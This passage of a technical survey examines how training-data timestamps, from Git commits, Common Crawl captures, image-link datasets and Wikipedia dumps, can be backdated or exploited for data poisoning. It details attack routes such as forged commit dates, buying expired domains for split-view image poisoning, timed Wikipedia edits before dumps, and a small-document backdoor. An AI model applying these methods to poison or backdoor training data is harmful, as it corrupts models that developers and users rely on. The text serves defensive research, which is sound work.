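Ordinary Git use can change commit dates, so these counts don't measure fraud. Rebasing and amending reset the committer date automatically. Rebasing normally keeps the author date, but Git has options that reset it. Rapaport and colleagues found that both dates usually changed when someone rewrote a commit message. The counts also don't distinguish dates that moved earlier from dates that moved later.

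This method would also miss the simplest fraud, in which an attacker puts a false date on a commit before first pushing it, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. The researchers couldn't compare dates in the 6.7 million directly altered commits whose files had changed or moved, because there was no single new commit to match with each old one.

Their study of licence files shows how new content can get into an old history. In 32,169 repositories, someone had altered a licence file in past commits on the main branch, the version of the project that most people use. The researchers could identify the licences before and after 65,688 of these alterations. About 14% of those replaced every licence with a different one, so the project could appear to have had its new licence all along.

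An attacker who controls an old repository could rewrite a commit from 2015, keep its dates and push the result, and only someone with an earlier copy would notice. Choosing popular projects doesn't rule this out. Rapaport and colleagues found altered histories in 3.3% of GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from users), compared with 0.3% of those with one star or none.

### Dates that can't be right

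Some commit dates are obviously false. Flint and colleagues searched three collections of GitHub projects for commits dated before November 1990, when the early version-control program CVS came out. They also looked for commits dated in the future or before their parent commits.

| Main language | Commits | Before November 1990 | In the future | Before their parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 23,229,406 | 3,612 | 11 | 13,599 |
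| Kotlin | 11,022,118 | 6 | 0 | 2,635 |
| Python | 5,427,215 | 20 | 4 | 12,275 |

Only about one Git commit in 11,000 had an implausibly old date. The paper's headline figure of almost 50,000 old dates comes mostly from a fourth collection, of projects that used Subversion, an older system. Of the old Java commits, 3,576 had a timestamp of exactly zero, which stands for 1 January 1970. The researchers managed to check the messages of 3,153 old Git commits, and 90% of those messages contained a label from a tool that copies Subversion projects into Git.

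When a commit was dated before its parent, the median gap was less than half a day in all three languages, which suggests wrong clocks and time zones. In one case, a commit made on GitHub's website was dated 43 minutes before its parent, presumably because the parent came from a computer whose clock was fast.

A few false dates are deliberate and harmless. The history of the Go programming language starts with a commit by Brian Kernighan dated 1972, more than 30 years before Git existed. Dorner, Capraro and colleagues (2022) interpret it as a tribute to Kernighan's "hello world" memo in *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source*. That date is obviously false, but an attacker could use the same method to date a commit to 2015, and the commit would pass all of Flint and colleagues' checks.

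Flint and colleagues suggest that researchers discard commits from before 2014, which would remove about 98% of the out-of-order commits in their test. That may suit a study of recent programming habits, but a defender who counts time would lose the oldest data, which are the most valuable, and would still accept a false date from 2015.

Other researchers have trusted the dates. In *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019) used the earliest commit containing a file to date its first appearance, for about four billion files in Software Heritage. In their data, 0.75% of the dates fell on 1 January 1970 and 0.1% were in the future. They acknowledged that people can forge commit dates, but noted that earlier studies considered this marginal.

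Dating each file by its earliest commit is reasonable for drawing a growth curve over 40 years, since a few thousand forged dates would barely move the curve. It would be dangerous for dating individual files, because an attacker could copy last week's file into a new repository and commit it with a date in 2009. The file would then be dated 2009 wherever it appeared, including in repositories with accurate dates.

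### From laptop to archive

In an invented example, a programmer wrote one file in 2015, and an attacker wrote another in March 2026 and set the clock back before committing it.

| Event | Honest file | Attacker's file |
|---|---|---|
| Author and committer date | 4 May 2015 | 4 May 2015 |
| GitHub receives the push | 6 May 2015 | 10 March 2026 |
| Software Heritage first saves the file | 20 November 2017 | 2 September 2026 |

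A defender who relies on commit dates can't tell the two files apart. The attacker could date any number of files to any year, without needing an old account.

Push dates give the attacker's file its true date. Andreina and colleagues point out that nobody can fake a push date from their own computer, because GitHub's server sets it. GH Archive, a public service, has recorded GitHub events since 2011, including pushes and the commits in them. The defender has to find the push that delivered the specific commit, because an attacker with an old repository could otherwise benefit from the date of the repository's first push.

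GH Archive can also miss events. Andreina and colleagues used it to estimate how quickly other cryptocurrencies adopted security fixes from Bitcoin, whose code they had copied. Release notes showed that Litecoin had adopted one fix after 28 days, but the estimate from GH Archive's push records was 529 days. An error like this can only make code look newer than it is. GH Archive also leaves out other hosting sites and anything before 2011.

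The archive date is also safe from backdating if the defender looks up the file by its hash. The attacker's file can't have an archive date before March 2026, because Software Heritage couldn't save a file that didn't exist. If the defender instead uses the date of the first visit to the repository's address, the attacker can backdate the file by putting it in a repository that the archive first visited years ago. First-seen dates for web pages have the same weakness. The drawback of the archive date is that it makes the honest file look two and a half years too new.

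### What code training sets keep

A developer who uses a ready-made collection depends on the dates its builders kept. The best-known collections are in a series called The Stack. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* called The Stack v2 the industry standard.

Most of the code in The Stack v2 comes from the Software Heritage data of 6 September 2023, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). *The Software Heritage Graph Dataset* (Pietri, Spinellis and Zacchiroli, 2020) describes how these data link files and commits to the state of each repository when the archive visited it. The builders of The Stack v2 kept only the latest commit on each repository's main branch.

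All of that code therefore existed by 6 September 2023, so an attacker who started in 2024 can't have added to it. To date a single file more precisely, a developer can trace it through the archive's records to its commits and to the visits that found them. The date of the latest commit alone isn't enough, because it applies to the whole repository. If the owner corrected the instructions in 2023, a file untouched since 2014 would get a 2023 date. If the owner forged the date of that commit, every file would get the forged date.

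The dates in the first version of The Stack describe repositories, not individual files. The field list from Oumi, which makes software for training models, includes the first and last times that users starred a repository, copied it or raised an issue about it. A project that got its first star in 2014 can contain a file from 2021. If several repositories contain the same file, the deduplicated version names only the first in alphabetical order, according to BigCode's *the stack dedup*, and the file may have first appeared in a different one.

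Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has since released The Stack v3, which *Fresh Data for Coding Models* describes as a new crawl of GitHub. The fields in Hugging Face's *stack v3 full* include the ID of the commit that the crawler copied and the repository's creation date. The creation date would make a poor birth date, because anyone with an old repository can add new files to it. But it could help a defender notice suspicious commits. If a repository created in 2026 contains a commit dated 2012, either someone moved the project from elsewhere or the commit's date is false.

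The Stack v2 also lets programmers have their code removed from later releases, so someone who controls an old repository can take old samples out of the collection, much as the owner of an old Reddit account can.

### Long gaps between visits

If an archive visits a repository every g days, the date it records for a new commit can be up to g days late. The average delay is about g/2 days if commits arrive evenly.

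Many repositories have no second visit to measure from. Rapaport and colleagues started with more than 310 million repositories and packages in the August 2024 data and had to exclude 199 million (64%) because the archive had visited them fewer than twice. Some of these may have been new. But if the archive has visited a repository only once, all the code it first found there gets the same date, whether the code was a week or ten years old.

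Gaps between visits can also make dates late. If the archive visits a project in November 2017 and next returns in May 2021, code pushed in December 2017 and code pushed in April 2021 would both be dated May 2021. The first date would be 41 months late, and the second would be one month late.

Copies of a file shorten the delay before the archive first records it. Software Heritage stores identical files only once, so a defender can use the date of its first visit to any repository that contained the file. Rousseau and colleagues found that some files appear in more than 100,000 different commits, and the archive probably reached at least one copy of such a file early. Choosing the earliest visit date is safe, unlike choosing the earliest commit date.

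Late archive dates can make a short attack look long, as refreshed dates on news pages can. If an attacker pushes 300 repositories in one week, and the archive collects the first that month and the last 30 months later, the attack appears to last 31 months by archive date.

Push dates would put each of the 300 in the right week if GH Archive recorded its push. A defender can look up both dates and use the earlier one, because neither can fall before the code became public if both services kept honest records.

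## Crawl dates in Common Crawl

Common Crawl visits ordinary web pages, saves copies and records when it did so, much as Software Heritage does for code. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) describes monthly crawls of two to three billion addresses, which supply most open collections of training text and part of the data behind many commercial models. Publishers cannot choose the capture time, but it helps a defender only if it reaches the training set still attached to the text that was captured.

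### From request to training text

When the crawler requests a page and gets a response, it writes three records to the archive: the request, the response and some metadata. Thompson (2024) explains in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* that a separate index lists every capture with its address, the time to the second, a fingerprint of the content and the copy's position in the archive. For example, the index lists a capture of the official specification of XML, a data format, at 17:36:57 on 13 June 2021.

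Developers then extract the text, filter it and remove duplicates, and at each step they can keep the capture time or drop it. A football story in a text collection on Hugging Face still has its full capture time, 21:02:45 on 19 February 2017. A reader's comment on the story was already months or years old by then, so a capture can come long after publication. The comment's exact age is unclear because the extraction ran it together with the user's name. The heading is "GJ232149d ago", so the comment may have been 149 or 2,149 days old.

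Other collections keep only the name of the crawl, such as CC-MAIN-2015-35, whose last number is the week of the year. Thompson's *LURID3* (2024), a research plan with working notes, gives start and end times for 11 crawls, which took from 8 to 15 days. In ten of them, the last capture came during or before the named week. The exception is CC-MAIN-2015-35, which ran from 27 August to 5 September, although week 35 ended on 30 August. A developer who converted that name into a month would date a page published on 2 September to August. With monthly periods, this error would backdate the page by one period without any action by an attacker.

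### Turning capture times into sample dates

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) studies how to keep language models up to date. It uses 114 Common Crawl releases, from May 2013 to July 2024, and dates all the text in each by its release month. The collection contains 29 trillion tokens, and the training text was drawn from a subset of 2.9 trillion. Common Crawl releases pages only after capturing them, so the release month may be slightly later than the capture but never earlier.

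Li and colleagues also kept later months from affecting earlier ones. They removed near-duplicates only within each month, and they left out an earlier project's quality filter because it had been trained on data from all months. They wanted a realistic simulation, but a defender needs the same rule. If a filter trained on 2024 pages decides which 2013 pages to keep, an attacker who publishes in 2024 may be able to get 2013 pages removed, which counts as poisoning with a 2013 date in Wang and Feizi's model.

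DHPLT, the set of dated text collections in 41 languages, draws on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive and keeps the exact capture time of every document. Fedorova and colleagues sampled up to a million documents per language from each of three periods (2011 to 2015, 2020 to 2021, and 2024), with gaps between them to make changes in language easier to see. As a check, they looked at which words appeared in contexts similar to those of "AI". In the first period these words mostly related to video game characters, in the second they included chatbots and machine learning, and in the third ChatGPT. So crawl dates follow real changes across a million documents, even with old pages mixed in, but this check doesn't show how accurate any one document's date is.

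The third collection, TiC-DataComp, has 12.7 billion pairs of images and captions. If a pair appears in several crawls, *TiC-CLIP* keeps the copy from the earliest crawl and dates it to the month of that crawl. The paper calls this date a reasonably accurate proxy, on average, for when a page was uploaded. Its evidence is a plot in the appendix that compares 10,000 crawl dates with Flickr's upload dates. The plot shows a clear trend, but *TiC-CLIP* doesn't report an average error or say how many dates were off by years. A clear trend doesn't rule out large errors, because the two sets of dates would be perfectly correlated even if every crawl date were exactly three years late.

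As with the harbour photo, the crawl date doesn't cover the image itself. *TiC-CLIP* doesn't say when its builders downloaded the images, but it does say that they repeated the process of DataComp, a project from 2023, and that they lost about 0.1 billion pairs that were no longer online. The downloads therefore almost certainly took place in about 2022 or 2023, even for pairs dated 2014. If someone changed the file behind a link in the meantime, the new image has a date up to nine years too early. (The section on image links describes attacks that use this gap.)

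### The date a server claims

A server can send a Last-Modified header with a page, which is meant to give the time the page last changed. This header might help correct crawl dates that are too late. For example, a page crawled in 2023 with a Last-Modified date of 2011 could perhaps be dated to 2011.

Thompson found the Last-Modified header on about 17% of successful responses, both in the crawl of August 2019 and in a sample from the crawl of September and October 2023. In the 2023 sample, most of the dates fell on the two days when the crawler collected the pages, 21 and 29 September. Thompson also compared the Last-Modified time with the capture time for 7.4 million pages. The two were identical to the second for 53% of the pages and within three seconds of each other for 70%.

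The servers most likely built half of these pages when the crawler requested them and labelled them with the current time, since people can't have edited that many in the second the crawler arrived. Many sites store their articles in a database and combine them with menus, adverts and recent headlines for each visitor, so a newly built page may contain a ten-year-old article.

Thompson's notes include a document that was created in response to the crawler's request. On 17 August 2019, the crawler requested a list of search results from a French public library. The server produced a PDF with an internal modification time of 00:40:16 on 18 August, French time, which is 22:40:16 on 17 August in universal time. The crawler recorded its capture one second later.

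Time zones also explain some of the remaining differences. Some Last-Modified times were exactly one, four or five hours before the capture, and others were exactly one or two hours after it. Thompson suggests that these servers also generated the pages on request but gave local time without labelling it as local. A time four hours before the capture, for example, fits the east coast of North America in September.

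For most pages that have a Last-Modified header, it only repeats the crawl date. For the others, a defender would have to trust the server, and an attacker who runs a server can send any date. The header can be badly wrong even without an attacker. In the 2019 crawl, 364,925 pages from more than 31,000 domains, mostly in Russia and nearby countries, had the same Last-Modified time, 04:29:37 on 24 April 2005. That time appeared again in the 2023 data. Thompson suspected a fault in Common Crawl's process or its starting list of addresses, but neither Thompson nor Common Crawl's staff had found the cause.

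### Corrections to Common Crawl's own times

Common Crawl's *Errata* lists known faults in its data. Only one entry concerns wrong capture times, and it applies to robots.txt files, in which site owners tell crawlers which pages they may visit. According to the full notice, these files may have wrong times in the crawls from CC-MAIN-2016-36 to CC-MAIN-2016-50 and from CC-MAIN-2018-34 to CC-MAIN-2019-47. Common Crawl stores robots.txt files separately from web pages, so the fault shouldn't affect the dates of training text.

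A capture time can be wrong by years. Thompson found a robots.txt file in the August 2018 crawl with a capture time in February 2009, nine and a half years too early. The name of the archive file containing it had the right period, a two-hour window on 19 August 2018. A developer can catch errors like this by checking that each capture time falls between the start and end of its crawl.

Another correction concerns revisit records, which are short entries that a crawler can write instead of saving an unchanged page again. Common Crawl's *WARC revisit metadata records* explains that the archive stored no revisit records before August 2018, and that until late 2024 these records lacked the metadata that accompanies full copies. As a result, there is less evidence of how long a page stayed the same, though the date it first appeared in the archive is unaffected.

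### Why old text keeps coming back

New crawls contain old text mainly because old pages are still online. Common Crawl chooses each month's addresses partly from its earlier crawls and favours well-linked sites. Paris and colleagues modelled the domains it covers as a permanent core that every crawl reaches and a changing remainder that crawls sometimes miss. They estimated that the core made up about 40% of domains between 2020 and 2025. An encyclopedia article on one of those core domains could appear in dozens of crawls.

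However, very few of the saved pages are identical from one crawl to the next. According to Thompson's notes, the overlap between any two crawls is less than 0.02, measured as the number of page fingerprints found in both divided by the number found in either. If the crawls are the same size, fewer than 4% of the pages in one have an exact match in the other. This is partly because each crawl picks different pages, and partly because some pages change slightly with every visit.

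Common Crawl tries to keep old pages out of its separate news collection, CC-NEWS. Liu (2021), in *[CC-NEWS] Time of Crawling vs Time of Posting*, asked in a user forum whether an article crawled in September must also have been posted in September. Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl replied that the crawler skips items more than 30 days old, but only if the publisher supplies a correct date. Old articles with missing or refreshed dates can get through. The crawler checks some news feeds every 90 minutes and others as rarely as every 90 days.

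### Which copy deduplication keeps

Developers remove duplicates so that a model doesn't train on the same text repeatedly. When the copies have different dates, the removal method also determines which date remains. For example, Common Crawl might save an article in March 2016, again in June 2019 after the author corrects a figure, and in February 2024 from another site that has a copy with different spacing.

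| Method | Text that remains | Date it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Remove exact duplicates | All three versions | 2016, 2019 and 2024 |
| Remove near-duplicates within each month | All three versions | 2016, 2019 and 2024 |
| Remove near-duplicates across all months, keep the earliest | 2016 version | 2016 |
| Remove near-duplicates across all months, keep the latest | 2024 version | 2024 |
| Keep the latest text with the earliest date | 2024 version | 2016 |

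The last method allows backdating. An attacker could copy the 2016 article, add one poisoned sentence and publish it in 2024. The software would match it with the original, keep the new text and date it 2016. Keeping the latest version with its own date also allows poisoning, because the attacker's copy would replace the 2016 original in the dataset.

Keeping the earliest version with its own date avoids both problems, since nothing published later can affect it, but it discards updates. Li and colleagues chose not to remove near-duplicates across months because a revised page may differ from the old one in only a few important facts. Their method also avoids backdating, but it leaves many versions of the same article in the collection.

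Even careful deduplication misses a lot. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found two copies of a text in C4, a widely used collection, that differed only in their spacing, although C4's builders had meant to remove any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once. Another collection, RefinedWeb, excluded all pages from Wikipedia's own site but still contained near-copies of its articles from other sites.

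### What old text does to a model's cutoff

*Dated Data* was the first paper to describe how these leftovers affect a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it is supposed to know nothing. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured how well various models predicted the opening of each version. The month whose versions a model predicted best was its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

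Models trained on the Pile dataset had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy it contains. The Pile includes that copy three times and has relatively little text from Common Crawl. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, most of them from Common Crawl.

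The Pile's developers also trained some models on a deduplicated version of the dataset. March 2020 was no longer the clear best month for those models, and their effective cutoff was earlier. Deduplication had removed the extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia but left many older versions from Common Crawl.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used grammar instead. They gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and looked at how likely the next word was to be "was" or "were" rather than "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense was less likely counted as the model's current year. Across 13 models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. Estimates from the *Dated Data* method were off by 2.71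 years.

That comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which was designed to find the version of Wikipedia that best matches what a model learned. For RedPajama, that version may well date from mid-2019, even though the model's training data run to 2023. The verb test gave 2021 for the same model, so older text skewed its estimate too, though less strongly. Van Adrichem and colleagues also found that the estimates for two models became two years later when training moved from general web text to a smaller, more carefully chosen set.

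Both methods measure what most of the training text was like. A few hundred backdated documents wouldn't noticeably change either result, so a defender can't use either method to find out whether an attacker has added documents to the older periods.

### First-seen dates and a deliberate attacker

Nobody seems to have tested first-seen dates from Common Crawl against a deliberate attacker, so the following argument is an inference from how crawls and fingerprints work.

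Suppose a defender dates each text by the earliest capture with the same fingerprint. An attacker who becomes active at time t₀ writes a new text at time s, and the crawler first saves it after a delay d. Then

first-seen date = s + d ≥ t₀.

The attacker can put the text at an old address, print a false publication date above it and send a false Last-Modified header, but none of this changes the crawl date. The first half of Wang and Feizi's assumption therefore holds for new text. The second half holds only if s + d is no later than t₁, the end of the attack.

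Here are four invented cases. In each, the attacker acts only on 10 March 2024.

| What the attacker publishes | Address first captured | Exact text first captured | Date by address | Date by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text at a new address | 15 April 2024 | 15 April 2024 | April 2024 | April 2024 |
| New text at a new address that the crawler is slow to find | 10 February 2025 | 10 February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
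| New text at an old address | 29 August 2015 | 15 April 2024 | August 2015 | April 2024 |
| An exact copy of someone else's old text at a new address | 15 April 2024 | 29 August 2015 | April 2024 | August 2015 |

In the first two cases, nothing is backdated, but both dates fall after the attack has ended. If both texts belong to the same attack, a one-day attack appears to last 11 months, from April 2024 to February 2025, which is longer than the 6 to 9 months that the HuffPost experiment could cover. A guarantee based on earliness is less affected, because delay can only make an attack seem to have started later than it did.

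The possible delay depends on the crawler. Common Crawl's monthly releases began in spring 2014, according to its *March/April 2020 crawl archive now available* (2020), and there have been gaps since. Common Crawl says its recent crawls last about two weeks each, so a page published just after one ends can't be captured until the next. Paris and colleagues estimated that a crawl reaches about 78% of the domains in their model. If each crawl were an independent draw, two crawls in a row would both miss about 5% of domains. A single page can go uncaptured for much longer, because a crawl doesn't save everything on the domains it reaches.

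Mistakes can add to the delay. Common Crawl reports in its errata that a faulty setting blocked some domains under country codes from September 2022 to October 2023. A page that first appeared on one of them in October 2022 might have a first-seen date more than a year late. An attacker can also deliberately cause a delay by barring the crawler and lifting the ban months later.

In the third case, new text replaces the old text at the same address. Dating by address alone makes the new text look more than eight years too old, while dating by content makes it look about a month too new.

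The fourth case is a weakness of dating by content. The copied text existed in 2015, so its date is correct, but the attacker could post a thousand copies and all would be dated August 2015. If the developer trains on every copy, the attacker has added a thousand samples to an old period. The developer can prevent this by keeping only one copy of each text.

The fingerprint also has to cover everything the model will train on. If the developer keeps both an article and the comments below it, a fingerprint of the article alone won't detect changes in the comments. Fingerprinting the extracted text instead of the whole page would be a reasonable compromise, because a new advert would no longer make an old article look new.

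Common Crawl's index uses an older fingerprint, SHA-1, and researchers have shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. An attacker could publish a harmless file, wait for the crawler to save it and later replace it with a poisoned one that has the same fingerprint. But the attacker has to prepare both files together, so this attack can't give a new file the date of a page that someone else wrote years ago. A developer who still has the archived copies can compute stronger fingerprints from them.

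First-seen dates also don't protect old samples from removal. Cheng and colleagues mention that Common Crawl removed New York Times articles from recent crawls because of copyright concerns. If site owners can have pages removed from older crawls too, someone who buys an old domain might be able to have samples from 2015 deleted.

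## Image links and Wikipedia dumps

Common Crawl stores a copy of every page it dates, so the date and the text stay together. Most large image datasets store only a link to each image, and developers download the images later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could use this delay to replace the images at links already in a dataset. They called this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainers and its users see different content at the same address.

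"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also describes an attack on Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a copy of all its articles, called a dump. A dump contains the text itself, so a bad edit made shortly before the dump stays in it even if another editor removes the edit from the website minutes later. The paper calls this frontrunning poisoning, because the bad edit reaches the dump before editors can remove it. Neither this attack nor the one on image links requires a false date.

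### Old entries with new images

LAION-400M, released in 2021, is a list of 408 million image addresses with captions. Maintainers of such lists leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. The images linked in a later list, LAION-5B, take up several hundred terabytes.

An outsider can't change the addresses and captions in the published list, but the websites at those addresses can return something else. Website owners rent their domain names, and if an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what its old addresses return. Criminals have already done this with the domains of closed banks, among others. This has the same effect as a Flickr member replacing a photo, except that the attacker doesn't need anyone's account.

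In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then worked out what share of the images an attacker could control for $1,000. These are the results for six of the datasets, where the last two columns are minimums:

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
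|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M came out during the study, and the researchers checked it the same day. An attacker with $1,000 could already have taken control of 0.1% of its images. The maintainers had spent nearly a year building the list, long enough for some of the first domains to lapse.

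At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images.

To test whether so few images could do harm, Carlini and colleagues altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images with captions. For each of ten labels, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, to make the model assign that label to one chosen picture. This worked for 60% of the labels. In the same training run, they tried to make a widely used safety filter treat ten harmless pictures as indecent, replacing 1,000 images for each, and succeeded with 90% of them. They left all the captions unchanged, as a real attacker would have to.

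### Downloads and the search for real attacks

Split-view poisoning affects only people who download the images after the attacker takes over a domain. Many of these datasets were years old by 2022, so perhaps nobody was still downloading them.

Carlini and colleagues tested this by buying six expired domains from each dataset and recording requests for twelve months, starting in August 2022. Their server answered every request for an image with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nothing. It received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. They counted a download only if a single network address requested at least 90% of the dataset's links on their domains, including some on each of the six. At least half of that address's requests to their domains also had to be for that dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, these rules cut the number of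 addresses per month from 2,401 to 64.

They report that an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads over six months. The true number was probably higher, because the rules miss anyone who spread a download over several computers or who downloaded only part of a dataset, as most users of the largest lists do.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now returned different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images. Its new owner had bought the name to resell it and returned an advertisement in place of every image.

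LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had saved the original files. The researchers could only compare numerical summaries of the original images with their own downloads. By August 2022, about 183 million images had changed by this strict measure, on 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains. The researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

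This is good evidence that nobody was poisoning these two datasets on a large scale by 2022, but it doesn't cover the years since. It is weaker evidence against a small attack, since 1,000 bad images could easily go unnoticed among 183 million changed ones.

### What a hash check costs

Cryptographic hashes are a simple remedy for split-view poisoning. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image along with its link. The developer downloads the image, computes its hash and discards the image if that hash doesn't match the published one.

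The drawback is that websites constantly change their images for harmless reasons. They resize or crop them, save them in another format, or replace them with sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions 3M by comparing the original files from 2018 with a new download in 2023:

| | Images |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
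| Online and identical to the original | 1.1 million |

A developer who required matching hashes would lose 1.8 million images that were still online and keep only a third of the original dataset. Almost all the changes were presumably harmless, since the search of the same dataset had found only advertisements.

A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when someone resizes an image, would save most of these images. COYO-700M includes such hashes. But researchers have shown how to alter an image to match another image's perceptual hash, so these hashes detect accidental changes better than deliberate ones.

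A defender who counts time doesn't have to discard the changed images. Images that match their hashes can keep their old date, and the rest can get the date of the download. In the example, 1.1 million images would stay in 2018 and 1.8 million would move to 2023. An attacker's new image would then never get a date earlier than the attack. But the older periods would have much less data, and the newest period would contain all the doubtful images.

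Without hashes, the only safe date for any of the images is the download date. If the developer uses the date of the list instead, then

greatest possible backdating = download date − date of the list entry.

Downloading images in 2026 from a 2018 list of links leaves eight years in which the images at those links could have changed. TiC-DataComp has the same problem because it dates each image by the crawl that found its link.

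A matching hash shows only that the image hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. The hashes for LAION-400M presumably come from a later download, because the original files are gone. If a domain changed owners between the list's release and that download, the hash would match the new owner's image. A matching image should therefore get the date of the hash, which may be later than the date of the list.

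### Which datasets now have hashes

When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only PubFig and FaceScrub, both small collections of faces, came with hashes of their images. Neither had an official download program, and most people used scripts written by others. Of the six most popular scripts for each dataset, only one checked the hashes, and PubFig users had to run that check separately.

The researchers wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets. By 2024, six of the datasets had SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. No other maintainers seem to have announced hashes since then.

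Developers may not use hashes even when they are available. The check in img2dataset is optional, and Carlini and colleagues say that LAION-400M's hashes are optional too because many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Developers also need to know what a hash covers. LAION-5B's earlier hashes were computed from each image's address and caption, so they stay the same even if the image at that address changes.

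Reviewers at a 2024 security conference objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had come out without them since their paper first appeared. Both points are fair. The defence was well known, but losing two thirds of a dataset to it gives maintainers a reason not to require it.

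### Four dates for one article

Developers usually train on Wikipedia's dumps rather than its live pages, because Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the site. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model. *wikimedia_filtered*, a more recent text collection, is based on the March 2025 dumps and contains only the latest version of each page.

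An article in a dump has several dates. In this invented example, someone adds a false claim to an article about a bridge:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| An editor creates the page | 12 March 2008 |
| An honest editor makes the last good change | 9 November 2019 |
| The attacker edits the page | 1 June 2022, 14:10 |
| The dump program copies the page | 1 June 2022, 14:40 |
| Another editor undoes the attacker's edit | 1 June 2022, 15:05 |

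The dump itself also has a date, in this case 1 June 2022.

Using the article's creation date as the birth date would backdate the false claim by 14 years, just as the date of a web address backdates a new comment. The safest choice is the revision date, which Wikipedia's server records for every edit. It is correct for the attacker's words but too late for the rest of the article, most of which may date from 2008.

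For a page edited around the time of a dump, the dump date is close to the revision date but can be slightly too early. English Wikipedia's dump used to take nearly a day, so a dump labelled 1 June could contain an edit from the morning of 2 June. For a page last edited in 2019, a 2022 dump date is more than two years too late. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, keeps dump dates separate from revision dates by recording them in their own file.

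The full-history dumps contain every revision of every page. According to *meta history*, a guide to their format, each revision has its own timestamp and a hash of its text. But if someone renames a page, the dump lists all its old revisions under the new title, so a developer who trains on titles could date words in the new title to the year of an old revision, such as 2008.

### How many bad edits would get through

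Editors undo most vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time is unlikely to be on the page when the dump program copies it. But in 2022 the program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia published the program's progress. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could estimate to within about an hour when the program would reach a given article.

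They then measured how quickly editors undo changes, using all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by typical words in the editors' comments, and assumed that each one undid the edit immediately before it. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after that edit.

The researchers estimated from these measurements that an attacker could get a bad edit into the dump for 6.5% of English articles. The estimate is much lower than 32% because it is deliberately cautious. They knew only a range of times in which the program had copied each article, so they counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the range began and survived until it ended.

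The estimate may be too low because it assumes only one attempt per article, and a real attacker could try again after a reversion. But the researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight and ignored the limits and bans that Wikipedia imposes on people who make many bad edits. They say these restrictions would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia.

They made no edits to Wikipedia, for ethical reasons, so they calculated the figure rather than measuring it in a trial. Graf and colleagues add that Carlini and colleagues did not track the poisoned text through text extraction and quality filtering, which remove some pages before training. This may matter less for Wikipedia than for other sites, since developers often train their quality filters to prefer text that resembles Wikipedia's.

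If 6.5% of edits succeed, an attacker would need almost 4,000 edits to plant 250 poisoned documents, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. That many bad edits around one dump might well attract attention. The risk is greater for attacks that need only a few articles on a narrow subject.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. The low figures can understate the risk, because the researchers could not narrow down the copying times as well in languages with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, and their cautious method then gave a very low result. Multilingual models also tend to depend more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

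### Random order and a one-day hold

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the dumps. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that nobody could tell when the program would reach a particular one. If editors take an average time Δ to undo a bad edit and the whole dump takes time L, then

share of articles protected = 1 − Δ/L.

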